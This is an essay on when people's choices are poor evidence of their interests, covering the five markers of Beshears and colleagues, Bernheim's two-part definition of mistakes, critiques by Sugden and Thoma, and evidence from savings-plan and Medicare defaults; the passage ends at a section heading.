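# When Choices Are Unreliable Guides to What People Want: Criteria for Separating Revealed from Normative Preferences

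## Revealed preferences, normative preferences and the five markers

A person's revealed preferences are the ranking of options that would make sense of what the person chose. Normative preferences are the ranking that represents the person's actual interests, by the person's own standards. Economists usually assume that the two coincide, and many of their conclusions about which policies leave people better off depend on this. The assumption holds well enough for some choices and badly for others. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) named five circumstances in which it is likely to fail: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices between the present and the future. Each is a marker, a feature of the circumstances of a choice that makes revealed and normative preferences more likely to differ.

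### How choice came to stand for welfare

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, so that economists could stop making claims about pleasure and other states of mind. His method infers preferences by comparing what a person chose with what they passed up. Laffont (2018), in *Revelation of Preferences*, writes that a rational consumer who buys one basket of goods when a cheaper one was available must prefer the basket they bought. Inferring a whole ranking requires many such observations, and they must be consistent. For example, someone who chooses tea when coffee is available must not choose coffee from a longer menu that has both.

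Most economists never went as far as Samuelson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they still think of preferences as evaluations in people's minds, and they treat choices as evidence of those evaluations.

Either way, the ranking so far only describes behaviour. An economist needs further premises to draw conclusions about welfare, and in 2016 the Stanford economist Douglas Bernheim spelled out three that the profession usually leaves unstated: that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, that our judgements come from coherent and stable preferences, and that those preferences guide our choices because we choose with the aim of benefiting ourselves. Suppose a policy will cause a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. Whether that is good for her seems a matter of opinion. The premises are useful because they let an economist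 replace that question with a factual one: which of the two would Norma choose?

Both moral and practical arguments support the first premise. It is Norma's life, and an outsider who overrules her is guessing, because nobody else has direct access to how things feel to her.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, describes a cautious version of the inference from preferences to welfare, on which preferences are evidence of what is good for people so long as people seek their own benefit and judge it well. The first condition often fails because people choose with others in mind, or out of commitment to a tradition or a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this to be a reason why preference cannot be tied tightly to both choice and welfare. The 2008 paper is mostly about failures of the second condition, where people seek their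 own benefit but misjudge it.

The paper begins with a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. She has presumably tasted both, and she will know within a minute whether she likes what she got. No parent, economist or government has reason to think she is mistaken about which flavour is better for her, and Beshears and colleagues say that ice cream parlours should cater to her taste and the government should respect it.

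The paper's next example is an adult who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock. Taken at face value, this choice reveals a strong liking for the stock or a remarkable appetite for risk. But in surveys, American workers on average rate their employer's stock as less risky than a diversified mutual fund, which spreads money over many companies. That belief is wrong, and it would lead a careful person to make the same choice. So the choice probably reveals something about her, but part of what it reveals is confusion about risk, and we can't tell how large a part from the choice alone.

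Fumagalli separates three possible accounts of a person's interests: the person's actual preferences; the informed preferences the person could form with accurate information and some thought; and the ideal preferences the person would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability. The worker actually prefers the stock, so under the first account the choice needs no correction. Beshears and colleagues define normative preferences as those that represent a person's actual interests, which is compatible with either of the other two accounts.

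### Frames and the welfare-relevant domain

A frame is a condition that affects what someone chooses but not how good the options are for them. Bernheim gives the example of Norman, who has to order lunch for a meeting a week away. He may order the salad if asked at one o'clock, when he has just eaten, but the sandwich if asked at four, when he is hungry. The hour is a frame because each meal will be the same next week whenever he orders it.

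Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call a frame an "ancillary condition". Their typical examples are when a person chooses, how the alternatives are presented, the presence of a default, and exposure to an arbitrary number that pulls a later estimate towards it. To tell a frame from a real property of an option, they suggest imagining that someone else makes the decision. If a planner has to give a woman either a red car or a green one, the planner can sensibly ask which she would pick, because the colour stays the same whoever chooses. The circumstances in which she would have chosen do not carry over to the planner's decision.

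The distinction between the frame and the good being chosen can be subtle. Norman's hunger when he orders is part of the frame, but his hunger when he eats is not, since a hungry man gets more out of a sandwich. One could even insist that Norman cares about the act of ordering itself, so that a sandwich ordered at four is a different good from a sandwich ordered at one. His choices would then no longer conflict, but they would also be useless to a planner who has to order for him, because none of the planner's options is a sandwich that Norman ordered. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line in different places, and ask only that they do it openly.

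When the frame changes a person's choice, an analyst has two conflicting pieces of evidence about that person and may want to discard one. The welfare-relevant domain is the set of choices the analyst keeps as evidence of a person's interests after excluding the unreliable ones. For example, voters tend to favour candidates listed first on a ballot. An analyst who wanted to know whom voters really favour might exclude their choices from long printed lists and keep their choices between two names placed on a screen so that neither comes first. The choices kept would be the welfare-relevant domain.

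The remaining choices may still conflict after bad evidence is excluded. Norman, for example, may choose differently at one o'clock and at four despite being equally clear-headed at both times. For such cases Bernheim and Rangel propose a deliberately modest rule, under which one option counts as better than another for a person only if, within the domain, the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone's price for an object varies between $3 and $5 across sound frames, the analyst concludes only that the object is worth between $3 and $5 to that person.

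This modesty reflects a doubt that there is always a definite ranking to find. Bernheim thinks it more likely that people weigh the different aspects of their experience only when something calls on them to, and that the weights change with the occasion. Many economists instead write as if people already had complete "true preferences" that their choices express more or less accurately. If Bernheim is right, a person's normative preferences may have gaps that even carefully selected evidence cannot fill. The worker with the employer's stock is still making a mistake, because the problem there is a false belief. But an analyst should not treat every inconsistency as a sign of a hidden correct answer.

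### What the 2008 paper proposes

John Beshears, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian, then at Harvard, and James Choi, then at Yale, had between them done much of the research on American workplace savings plans that their paper draws on. They describe their position as a compromise between accepting every choice as evidence of a person's interests and disregarding choices altogether. The first step for economists is to know when to be suspicious of a choice. They call the five markers "red flags".

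Passive choice means accepting someone else's default. It may reflect procrastination, or a belief that the default is a recommendation, more than any liking for the result. Complexity leads people to put off decisions, avoid options that are harder to understand, or misjudge the value of those options. Limited personal experience matters because people learn what suits them largely from feedback, and some decisions, such as how much to save for old age, give almost none until it is too late. Third-party marketing can attach people to a product, or persuade them to pay far too much for it, for reasons that have more to do with the seller's interests than with theirs. Choices between the present and the future are suspect because people often plan one thing and do another when the moment arrives, so their behaviour contains two conflicting rankings.

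Beshears and colleagues claim only that these circumstances make a gap between revealed and normative preferences more likely, not that a marker proves one. A worker can look at the default savings rate, think about it, and keep it because it is right. A drinker who prefers Pepsi in a blind test but enjoys Coke more out of a Coke bottle may not be making an error by buying Coke, and Beshears and colleagues are willing to accept that choice. An analyst also cannot tell from a marker which way a choice has gone wrong, since someone who stays at a default savings rate may be saving too little or too much.

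The last marker is a partial exception. If a person plans on Monday to start exercising on Tuesday, and on Tuesday always puts it off, the behaviour itself shows that the two choices cannot both express one stable ranking of the same options. But it does not show whether Monday's plan or Tuesday's delay better reflects the person's interests, and the authors say that settling this requires an additional normative assumption.

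The paper's evidence is mainly about saving and investing, and decisions about retirement plans tend to have all five markers at once. They involve a default, a long menu of funds, hardly any feedback, an industry with something to sell, and a payoff decades away. These decisions are therefore very useful for finding gaps between people's choices and their interests, but it is hard to tell from them how much each marker contributes separately.

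Identifying a doubtful choice doesn't show what the person would have wanted. The paper offers six ways to recover normative preferences. Structural estimation fits a model of behaviour that includes errors, then removes them. Active decisions require people to choose without a default. Asymptotic choice gives more weight to what people do after long experience. Aggregated preferences average over many people in the hope that errors cancel. Reported preferences come from asking people, and informed preferences come from experts and people with training in the matter.

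The authors consider none of the six methods ideal, and most of them involve a value judgement. A structural model has to assume which parts of behaviour to respect, for instance a person's attitude to risk but not their impatience. Averages mislead when most people err in the same direction, as the authors suspect they do with employer stock. Informed preferences require somebody to decide when education has become marketing. For these reasons, the authors want the methods used together, and their advice to governments gives great weight to agreement among them.

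That advice is cautious. If the only options were government paternalism and consumer autonomy, the paper would favor autonomy "without hesitation". Its model for a middle course is the doctor, who knows more about medicine than the patient but whose advice the patient may ignore. A government may advise in the same way if different measures of normative preference tend to agree and nobody has to obey. An opt-out default meets the second condition because people can leave it. Where the measures are ambiguous or contradict each other, the government should withdraw. The paper's example of a law that meets these conditions is the US Pension Protection Act of 2006, on the grounds that many measures of what households want to save agreed with one another and differed from what many households were saving.

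This rule seems sensible, but only to the extent that the measures are independent. Workers who say in a survey that they should save more may be repeating what financial experts have told them for years. If so, the reported preference and the expert opinion are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

A deeper worry is that the procedure may be circular, because applying the markers might require knowing in advance what people want. Bernheim points out that economists often identify mistakes by looking for choices that conflict with true preferences, and then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistaken. The markers are open to the same criticism. If an analyst distrusts defaults because people who accept them save too little, the analyst has already decided how much those people want to save.

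The other open question is whether the markers, which four economists worked out largely on savings plans, can also identify unreliable evidence in the data from which AI systems learn preferences. These data include behaviour logs, which record what users clicked, watched, bought or left unchanged, and people's ratings of a system's outputs. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, cite the 2008 paper and argue that algorithm designers have adopted economists' old assumption by training systems on user behaviour as if it showed what users rationally prefer. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, find that research on recommender systems, the software that selects what people see on shopping, video and social media sites, still lacks a coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

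## How to identify a mistake without assuming the preference

Bernheim points out that economists reason in a circle when they define mistakes by true preferences, and true preferences by the choices that are not mistakes. Either definition would be usable if the other had an independent basis, but an analyst who relies on both can confirm whatever preferences she assumed at the start.

Suppose a worker saves 3% of her pay when 3% is the default, and 8% when a form makes her write down a number. An analyst who thinks she wants to save will call the 3% a mistake and the 8% her true preference. An analyst who thinks she would rather have the money now will conclude the opposite, perhaps arguing that the form made her feel guilty. Both have applied the definitions correctly, but neither has a way to identify a mistake without first assuming how much she wants to save.

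### Four kinds of criteria

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) lists criteria economists use for setting a choice aside: misconceptions about particular facts, ignorance of general principles, conditions that impair understanding, reversals and other inconsistencies, choices of an option plainly worse than another, and choices that go against expert opinion. Depending on the criterion, the analyst has to look at the circumstances of the choice, the chooser's understanding, the pattern across several choices, or the content of the choice.

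Calling a choice a mistake because of what the person chose assumes that we already know what they want. In an example from Sunstein's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020), a car buyer called Sarah Masters turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. An analyst who calls this a mistake because the camera is worth more than $75 to her is assuming the value that her choice was supposed to reveal. Appeals to expert opinion have the same defect when the opinion is about what she should want.

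Assuming a preference is harmless in only a few cases. For example, some energy companies sell identical electricity under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Even Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who are among the severest critics of this field, accept in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that an economist may reasonably call this a mistake. The economist is still assuming that customers want to pay less for the same thing, but hardly anyone would dispute that.

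Patterns across choices can show that something besides the options is affecting what people choose. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and his co-authors discuss, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug as a gift and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with the mug or with the money, yet the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference. But we can't tell from the two numbers whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

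Evidence about what people understand is more promising because it concerns questions whose right answers do not depend on anyone's tastes. For example, an analyst can find out that an investor is wrong about a fund's 1% annual fee without knowing what the investor wants.

The five markers concern the circumstances of a choice. An analyst can tell that a choice was passive, complicated, unfamiliar, heavily marketed or about the future before learning what the person picked. A worker's choice to keep a default, for example, is suspect whether the default is 3% or 10%. Applying the markers therefore doesn't require assuming what the person prefers. Choices between the present and the future can also provide evidence through a pattern of behavior, as when someone makes a plan and then drops it.

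A criterion for identifying mistakes can still assume the preference if its justification does. For example, an analyst who distrusts defaults because people who accept them save too little is judging the content of the choice. If the reason is instead that many people with defaults don't know what rate they are saving at, it rests on evidence about understanding and doesn't depend on how much anyone ought to save. Much therefore depends on whether misunderstanding can serve as a basis for identifying mistakes.

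Bernheim and his co-authors treat failing a test of this sort as grounds for excluding a choice from the welfare-relevant domain, but they don't treat passing as proof that the choice is sound, since the person may have made a mistake the test does not cover. They consider wrongly excluding a good choice more serious than missing a mistake, because it is harder to repair, while an analyst can add further tests to catch what one test misses.

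### Bernheim's two-part definition

Bernheim defines a mistake by two conditions, neither of which refers to true preferences. The first is characterization failure, meaning that the person misunderstands which options are available or what they lead to, given the information they have. The second is that the person would choose another available option in a setting without that failure.

His best-known example is an American in London who looks left before stepping into the road, although he knows that British traffic comes from the right. Anyone nearby would pull him out of the way of a bus and expect him to be grateful. It is hard to explain why he has made a mistake without assuming that he wants to live. Calling his choice stupid gives other analysts no standard to apply to other cases. Relying on his later regret would favour his later view over his earlier one without giving a reason.

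Under the two-part definition, the analyst first looks for evidence of what the pedestrian understood. The pedestrian looked only to the left, people cross streets largely by habit, and he may say afterwards that he thought the road was clear. All of this suggests characterization failure. The analyst then needs to know what the pedestrian does when the failure is absent. When he looks both ways and sees a bus, he waits.

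The second part of the definition matters because people can make the right choice for the wrong reason. Suppose Norma has to choose between a closed red box of apples and a closed yellow box of pears. She looked inside both earlier, but she now misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas, which she likes better than apples, so she takes it. She has misunderstood her options, but she may not have made a mistake, because she may also like pears better than apples. If she would take the red box after looking inside both again, her original choice was a mistake and someone choosing for her should ignore it.

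Bernheim uses the same boxes to separate two kinds of regret. Norma might open the yellow box and say she wishes she had picked the red one, because apples would have made her happier. This may only mean that her tastes have changed since she chose. Or she might say that she had forgotten about the pears and would have picked the red box if she had remembered. An analyst can use this second remark as evidence of a mistake because it connects her choice to a false belief.

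The analyst only needs to know that Norma had forgotten the pears and would otherwise have chosen differently. The analyst doesn't need to know what she believed instead, so the analysis can leave out the bananas. Structural models of error, such as those listed among the methods in the 2008 paper on the markers, require more information because the analyst has to specify the whole process that leads from a person's aims to their choice.

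The method can also work when nobody knows the true probabilities. Suppose Norma has just sat a physics test and will pay up to $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes. No analyst can work out her real chance of passing, but she recalls passing 70% of her past science tests when the true figure is 90%. Once reminded of this, she will pay up to $80. If further questions turn up no other errors, the analyst uses the $80 valuation instead of the $60 one. Had someone offered her the security for $70 before the reminder, she would have refused it, and her poor memory would have cost her $10.

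### The compound-interest test

The most detailed example involves compound interest. Someone offers Norman two assets. One is a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days. The other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. Since 10 × 1.06<sup>15</sup> is 23.97, the two assets pay the same amount apart from rounding. Bernheim assumes that Norman cares only about how much he can spend and when, and that limits on his access to cash keep market interest rates from affecting his decision.

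Suppose Norman would pay up to $16 for the compounding asset and up to $20 for the plain one. This gap shows that the description affects what he will pay, and is therefore a frame, but the gap alone is not enough to conclude that he has undervalued the compounding asset by $4.

Norman may have forgotten about compounding, added 60 cents a day for 15 days, and expected $19. Or he may have understood that both assets pay about $24, but the two descriptions drew his attention to different things and led him to weigh waiting against spending in different ways. In that case neither figure is an error, and the analyst should conclude only that the asset is worth between $16 and $20 to him.

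To choose between these explanations, the analyst tests whether Norman understands compound interest. If he fails, the analyst has a reason to discard the $16 figure. That reason doesn't apply to the $20 figure, because Norman doesn't need to understand compounding to know what $24 is. If he passes, the test gives no reason to discard either figure.

With $20 as the benchmark, we can calculate the cost of Norman's error. He loses only when the price of the compounding asset is between $16 and $20, because he then refuses an asset he would be glad to have at that price. His loss shrinks from almost $4 at the bottom of that range to almost nothing at the top. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $30, his expected loss is 4² ÷ (2 × 30), or about 27 cents. Because the $4 gap is squared, doubling it would quadruple the expected loss.

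Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi used pairs of assets like these to evaluate a course in financial education. They could not assume that people choose well after taking a course, because that would have made the reasoning circular again. Instead, they compared the gaps of people who had taken different versions of the course with those of a control group. The main version taught people a good deal about compound interest, and their valuations moved in the direction one would hope, but it did not make them better off overall. People had responded to the course's motivational rhetoric rather than its substance, and they had changed their valuations indiscriminately. An analyst who looked only at test scores and the average direction of change would have judged the course a success.

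Bernheim holds other economists to the same burden of proof. In 2009, Chetty, Looney and Kroft reported that shoppers buy less when shelf prices include sales tax than when the tax is added at the till. They treated the purchases made without tax on the label as mistakes. That would follow if the shoppers had not known about the tax, but a survey of people leaving the store found that they did. They may have forgotten about it while shopping. Or a price that includes tax may make people think about paying the government and weigh the purchase differently. Bernheim objects that the study asserts characterization failure without proving it, even though its assumption about where the error lies is a natural one.

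### Wrong beliefs and wrong aims

In all these examples, someone is wrong about a fact or has lost sight of it. People might also want the wrong things, but Bernheim and his co-authors hold that no evidence could show that they do.

Bernheim and colleagues set out the argument with a simple model. A person has a set of available options *X*. Given what the person knows, each option *x* leads to various consequences with certain probabilities, which they write as *F*. The person's aims are a function *u* that ranks these bundles of consequences. The best choice is the option in *X* whose consequences *u* ranks highest. Someone may fall short of it in three ways:

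- by working from the wrong set of options or the wrong consequences, *Z* or *G* in place of *X* or *F*, which is characterization failure;
- by ranking the consequences with the wrong aims, *v* in place of *u*, which they call judgment failure;
- by having the facts and the aims right but failing to find or pick the best option, which they call optimization failure.

They call a choice improvable if a planner with the chooser's information and aims, but no limits on calculation, would choose differently. They prefer this word to "mistake" because a choice made by a rule of thumb can be improvable without being a mistake, if the effort the rule saves makes it worth using.

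It is hard to think of an observation that would show that *v* differs from *u*. Take the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they put too little weight on their health. A researcher might show that people never think about their health when they buy a drink, although they care about it, that they underestimate the risk of disease, or that they don't realise what the disease would do to their lives. Each finding would be a good reason to discount their choices, but each is about characterization. If someone knows the risk and the effects of the disease, has them in mind, and still thinks the drinks are worth it, the researcher can only repeat consequences that the person has already acknowledged.

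Sunstein disagrees. He thinks people can be wrong about what makes a life go well, and that this need not be a mere difference of opinion with the analyst. For example, their choices may lead them to die early and get far too little in return on any plausible account of welfare. He therefore treats respect for informed and unbiased choices as a working presumption that a regulator may sometimes set aside, with great caution.

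Sunstein also questions whether anyone can draw the line between aims and means. When Norma picks the apples, she may want an apple for its own sake, or as a means to a good snack, a good afternoon, or a good life. If her aim is a good life, nearly all her decisions are about means and therefore open to correction, but hardly any are if her aim is an apple. Bernheim answers that someone who knows apples and pears well will choose correctly between them however we describe her aim. Sunstein replies that people lack that familiarity for many choices.

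The objection about levels of abstraction seems more damaging to me, because an analyst could present almost any interference as help with means by choosing a suitable level. The safeguard is to require the analyst to identify a particular false belief each time, not just claim that the choice will not lead to a good life. Sunstein's other objection matters less here because normative preferences represent a person's interests by that person's own standards, so a critic who rejects those standards is discussing a different quantity.

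### What choices alone can reveal

Bernheim's definition requires evidence beyond the choices themselves, such as quiz answers, a remark or a record of where someone looked, and analysts often have none. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, claim that choices alone can sometimes show that a person is acting against their own interests.

In their model, an action affects a person's welfare directly and also by changing the person's psychological state. A rational chooser takes both effects into account. A fallible one takes the current state as given and overlooks the fact that the action will change it. Their introductory example is a man deciding whether to drink, where the alcohol is worth 1 to him and being drunk costs him 2:

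| | Drunk | Sober |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | −1 | 1 |
| Does not drink | −2 | 0 |

Drinking makes him drunk, so he can only get −1 by drinking or 0 by not drinking, and he would do better not to drink. But in either column, drinking gives him 1 more than not drinking, so if he treats his state as fixed, he drinks and gets −1.

He will do the same every night. Because his choices are consistent, an analyst who sees only those choices will find nothing wrong. This seriously limits any method that detects mistakes by looking for inconsistency.

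Other fallible choosers do show signs of error in their choices. A woman might pick only tea from a menu of tea, coffee and cocoa, but be happy with either tea or coffee when there is no cocoa. A rational chooser in the model would not do this, because her choices satisfy Arrow's axiom. Under that axiom, if any of her earlier picks remain after options are removed from a menu, she chooses exactly those. The woman breaks the axiom because she adds coffee to her picks when cocoa is removed.

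Her choices do satisfy two weaker conditions if she always chooses tea over cocoa. One is Chernoff's axiom, under which an option chosen from a menu is also chosen from any shorter version of that menu that still includes it. The other is a minimal consistency axiom, under which at least one option rejected from a menu is also rejected in a two-option choice against each chosen option. Dalton and Ghosal prove that the fallible procedure can account for any choices that satisfy both conditions. They conclude that a person whose choices satisfy both but break Arrow's axiom is typically not choosing in their own best interest.

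That result only shows what is typically true. A firmer conclusion requires observing the same pair of actions in two situations. In the first, a diner chooses between a restaurant where nobody may smoke and one that admits only smokers. In the second, she is at a restaurant that allows both and decides whether to smoke. If she picks the non-smoking restaurant in the first situation and smokes in the second, she acted against her interests in one of them.

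The result is ingenious, but its conditions are demanding, and Dalton and Ghosal themselves describe the settings where it applies as "very limited". The analyst has to see both situations, and the outcomes have to be the same in each, which is doubtful here because eating in a restaurant full of smokers is a different experience. The proof also assumes that one stable ranking of actions and states underlies both decisions. If Bernheim is right that people weigh things afresh on each occasion, the diner's two choices may conflict without either being a mistake. Even when all the conditions hold, the choices show only that one of the two decisions was wrong, and the analyst needs further evidence to tell which.

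### Whether a preference lies beneath the errors

Economists who believe in true preferences try to remove the errors that distort them. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and argue that it depends on an odd picture of human beings, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a psychological shell that interferes with it. Psychologists can explain the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside is supposed to reason or given grounds for thinking that it exists.

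Their evidence is a series of cases like the mug, where no fact seems to determine what the corrected choice would be. The Allais paradox is one of these cases. People first choose between $500,000 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $500,000 and a 10% chance of $2.5 million. Many take the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. This pair of choices is inconsistent under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Taking the safer option both times or the riskier option both times would be consistent, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one correction over the other.

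*Process, rationality and human wellbeing* (Dold, Harper and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar argument by Adam Oliver, who calls attributing inconsistency to error an "error error" and points out that people who choose inconsistently may not regard either choice as wrong. Fumagalli defends the older view in the same collection, partly because violations become much rarer among experienced people who have the time and incentive to learn, and because people tend to revise some inconsistent choices once they notice them. This is good evidence that people can become consistent and often want to, but it doesn't show that they are returning to a ranking they had all along. A student who noticed the inconsistency in the mug experiment could settle on $3, $7 or something in between.

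According to *The Econ within or the Econ above*, purification can rely on structural rationality, meaning how well a person's attitudes fit together, instead of on a faultless reasoning process in the person's head. This defence avoids the psychologically odd idea of an inner agent, but it still leaves open which of several coherent sets of attitudes to attribute to the person.

How much this criticism weakens the markers depends on how the analyst uses them. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, lists the 2008 paper by Beshears and colleagues among works that try to reconstruct consistent preferences from inconsistent behaviour. Thoma thinks this project fails whenever it insists on a complete ranking. An analyst who uses the markers only to decide which choices to distrust does not assume that such a ranking exists. Neither does Bernheim,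 given his doubts about true preferences, so the critics need a different argument against him.

### Whether the preferred frame is neutral

Sugden's 2018 book *The Community of Advantage* grouped Bernheim and Rangel's method with other kinds of purification, and Bernheim protested that this misrepresented it. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden concedes that leaving conflicts unresolved, as Bernheim does, involves no inner rational agent, and that he was unfair to call that part of the method unhelpful. He also accepts that there may be nothing wrong with correcting Norma's choice between the fruit boxes.

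Sugden criticizes the step where the analyst discards choices, and his main example is compound interest. An investment firm can tell customers a fund's annual percentage growth, or what $1,000 invested in 2012 would be worth now. Sugden compares these to two equally correct languages, with compound interest as the rules of translation. So when someone values an asset differently in each, Sugden sees no reason to treat the final sum as the true description and the rate of return as the confusing one.

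Bernheim defends himself by saying he assumes only that Norma cares about the size of the payments and when they arrive. Sugden answers that one could just as well say she cares about the rate of return. He adds that an ordinary person probably doesn't work out the payments first and then decide how much she minds waiting. If so, she may have had no definite belief about the final sum for the analyst to correct. The experimenters tested whether she knew some mathematics that economists use. Sugden considers it a form of "rationalistic elitism" to infer from her ignorance of that mathematics that she makes mistakes in everyday life.

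Bernheim suggests comparing the two descriptions by seeing what people would pay to have one translated into the other. Someone who has heard only the rate of return may pay to learn the final sum. If the same person, having heard only the final sum, would pay nothing to learn the rate, the two descriptions are not equally useful to that person.

This seems to me the right way to settle the question, though the answer may differ from person to person. A woman comparing an investment with a loan at 2% a day has a use for the rate. Norman has little use for it, since Bernheim's stipulations rule out such comparisons and he will eventually have dollars to spend. Sugden's point about the evidence is stronger. A quiz on compound interest shows that Norman lacks a principle, but the analyst still has to infer that he misjudged this asset. It would be better to ask him how much he expects to receive.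 If he says $19, he is wrong about the payout, which has nothing to do with economists' ideas of rationality. If he has no idea, he has priced the asset without knowing what it pays, which is still a reason to prefer his valuation of a payment described simply as $24.

### Whether the analyst can still defer to the chooser

Bernheim wants to correct people's choices while deferring to their own view of what is good for them. Thoma asks whether both are possible, and begins with a dilemma for anyone who thinks people have hidden preferences that their choices fail to express. If these preferences are real states of mind, then everyone who makes the inconsistent choices described by the Allais paradox is acting against their own better judgement at the time, which is hard to believe. If they are preferences the person would have under better conditions, they may have little to do with the person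 as they are now. Someone who knew everything might have no wish to read or learn, but reading clearly benefits the rest of us.

Thoma locates a person's interests in her desires, which are more basic than her preferences between options. A customer in a cafeteria wants food that is tasty, healthy and cheap, and she uses these desires to rank the snacks only when she has to choose. The ranking can then be wrong by her own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth may choose a worse dessert over a mince pie because she mistakenly thinks the pie contains meat. Since this choice conflicts with desires she already had, an analyst can identify the mistake without relying on personal tastes.

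This also answers a criticism by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, who argue that if people construct preferences only in the act of choosing, there is nothing to judge the choice against. Thoma replies that it can still be judged against their desires. Often these desires won't settle whether the choice was a mistake, since there may be no single correct way to trade taste against health. If the customer then takes whichever snack is at eye level, the analyst should leave open whether that was a mistake. Thoma wants a high burden of proof before anyone calls a choice a mistake, and thinks that with this safeguard Bernheim and Rangel's approach can respect people's own judgement.

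Sugden is not persuaded, because he thinks context affects the desires too. In his phrase, context-dependence "goes all the way down". What has just caught someone's attention may affect what matters to her as much as it affects her choice of snack.

Bernheim and Thoma can accommodate part of this. If desires shift with the occasion, more of a person's sound choices will conflict, and the analyst can conclude less. The second half of Bernheim's definition raises a harder problem. It requires comparing the person's choice with what they would choose without the misunderstanding, but removing a misunderstanding nearly always changes something else as well. Reminding Norma that she passed 90% of her tests corrects her memory, but it may also cheer her up, and she might pay more for the security for that reason alone. The course on compound interest had this fault, since it taught people the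 principle while its rhetoric changed their valuations. An analyst therefore needs some evidence that the information made the difference, perhaps from another group given the same encouragement without the facts.

Thoma raises another doubt, which applies even when the approach works as intended. Many liberals would let people pursue aims that are bad for them, out of respect for their right to run their own lives, and it is not obvious why that respect should end when people are wrong only about the means. The doubt applies most strongly to a government that overrules a choice. It applies less to an economist who only wants to know whether the choice is good evidence of what the person wants. Norma's choice of the yellow box is poor evidence of what she wants, even if nobody has the right to take it from her.

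## Passive choice

A worker who saves 3% of her pay because she never changed the default has chosen passively, and so has a driver whose car insurance renews automatically every year.

People do nothing for different reasons. The worker may think 3% is too low and plan to raise it next week, then put it off when next week comes. She may take the default as advice, assuming her employer gave it some thought. She may decide that a better rate is not worth the paperwork. She may never think about it. Or 3% may be exactly what she wants.

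The reason for her inaction determines what we can infer from it. If she is content, the default is her preference. If the paperwork deters her, we learn only that the gain from switching isn't worth the trouble to her. If she takes the default as advice and follows it, her choice is only as good as that advice. If she is procrastinating or hasn't noticed, we learn almost nothing about the rate she wants.

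### Enrolment in workplace savings plans

Most of the evidence comes from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many US employers offer. Workers pay in part of their salary, and the employer often adds a matching contribution. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that changed the default. Six months after hire, between 25% and 43% of workers had enrolled when they had to opt in, and between 86% and 96% when they had to opt out. Three of the four companies offered a large match, so many workers who did not enroll gave up extra pay.

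Enrolment rose by at least 50 percentage points at every company. If the workers were otherwise similar, the default determined whether at least half of them were in the plan. We can't tell from enrolment figures alone whether those workers wanted to be in it.

Surveys suggest that many employees were procrastinating. At one company, two-thirds of respondents said they were saving less than they should, and a third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. One likely cause is present bias, the extra weight people give to immediate costs and rewards.

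When a company began automatically enrolling new hires in its retirement plan, its other employees, to whom the default did not apply, moved their investments towards the default fund but did not move their contribution rates towards the default rate. Carroll, Choi and colleagues infer in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* that workers take the default as advice about where to invest but not about how much to save. They also doubt that forgetfulness explains much of why workers don't enroll. Among unenrolled workers who were mailed a survey about retirement saving, 3.3% of those who answered joined their plan within four months, compared with 3.7% of those who did not. This is weak evidence because only 123 people answered.

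In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salaries. Default enrolment raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. They ran further experiments to test explanations for this effect, and attributed most of it to present bias and the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

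### Random defaults in Medicare

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, offers drug coverage through private insurers. Some beneficiaries with low incomes can choose among several free plans, and Medicare picks one at random as each person's default when they turn 65. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 16% of new beneficiaries opted out at the start, and only 45% had done so within five years.

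In any given year, two-thirds of the people in this subsidised part of the programme are in a plan they were originally assigned at random. Enrolment in these plans therefore mostly reflects random assignment and is poor evidence of what people prefer.

The plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. When a plan becomes too expensive to qualify as free, its passive members get a new random default. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues compared these people with members of plans that narrowly still qualified. Reassignment reduced drug spending by 6.4% on average. The reduction was 12.6% for people whose new plan was among the worst available for the drugs they already took, and 4.3% for people whose new plan fit better.

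People assigned to their worst-fitting plan were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to make an active choice than those assigned to their best. If people stayed put because switching is a nuisance, the difference should be larger, since staying in a worse plan costs them more. For switching costs to explain so small a difference, they would have to vary very oddly, with 3.4% of people facing no cost, 92.4% facing a cost above $1,040, and hardly anyone in between.

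That explanation also implies that few people would choose actively on one occasion and passively on another. People are also randomly reassigned when their plan leaves the market. Among them, the explanation predicts that about 4% would choose this way, but 26.5% did. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues conclude that people mostly act when something draws their attention to the choice, regardless of how much they stand to gain. In this setting, staying with a plan is poor evidence that the plan is even good enough.

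### Requiring people to choose

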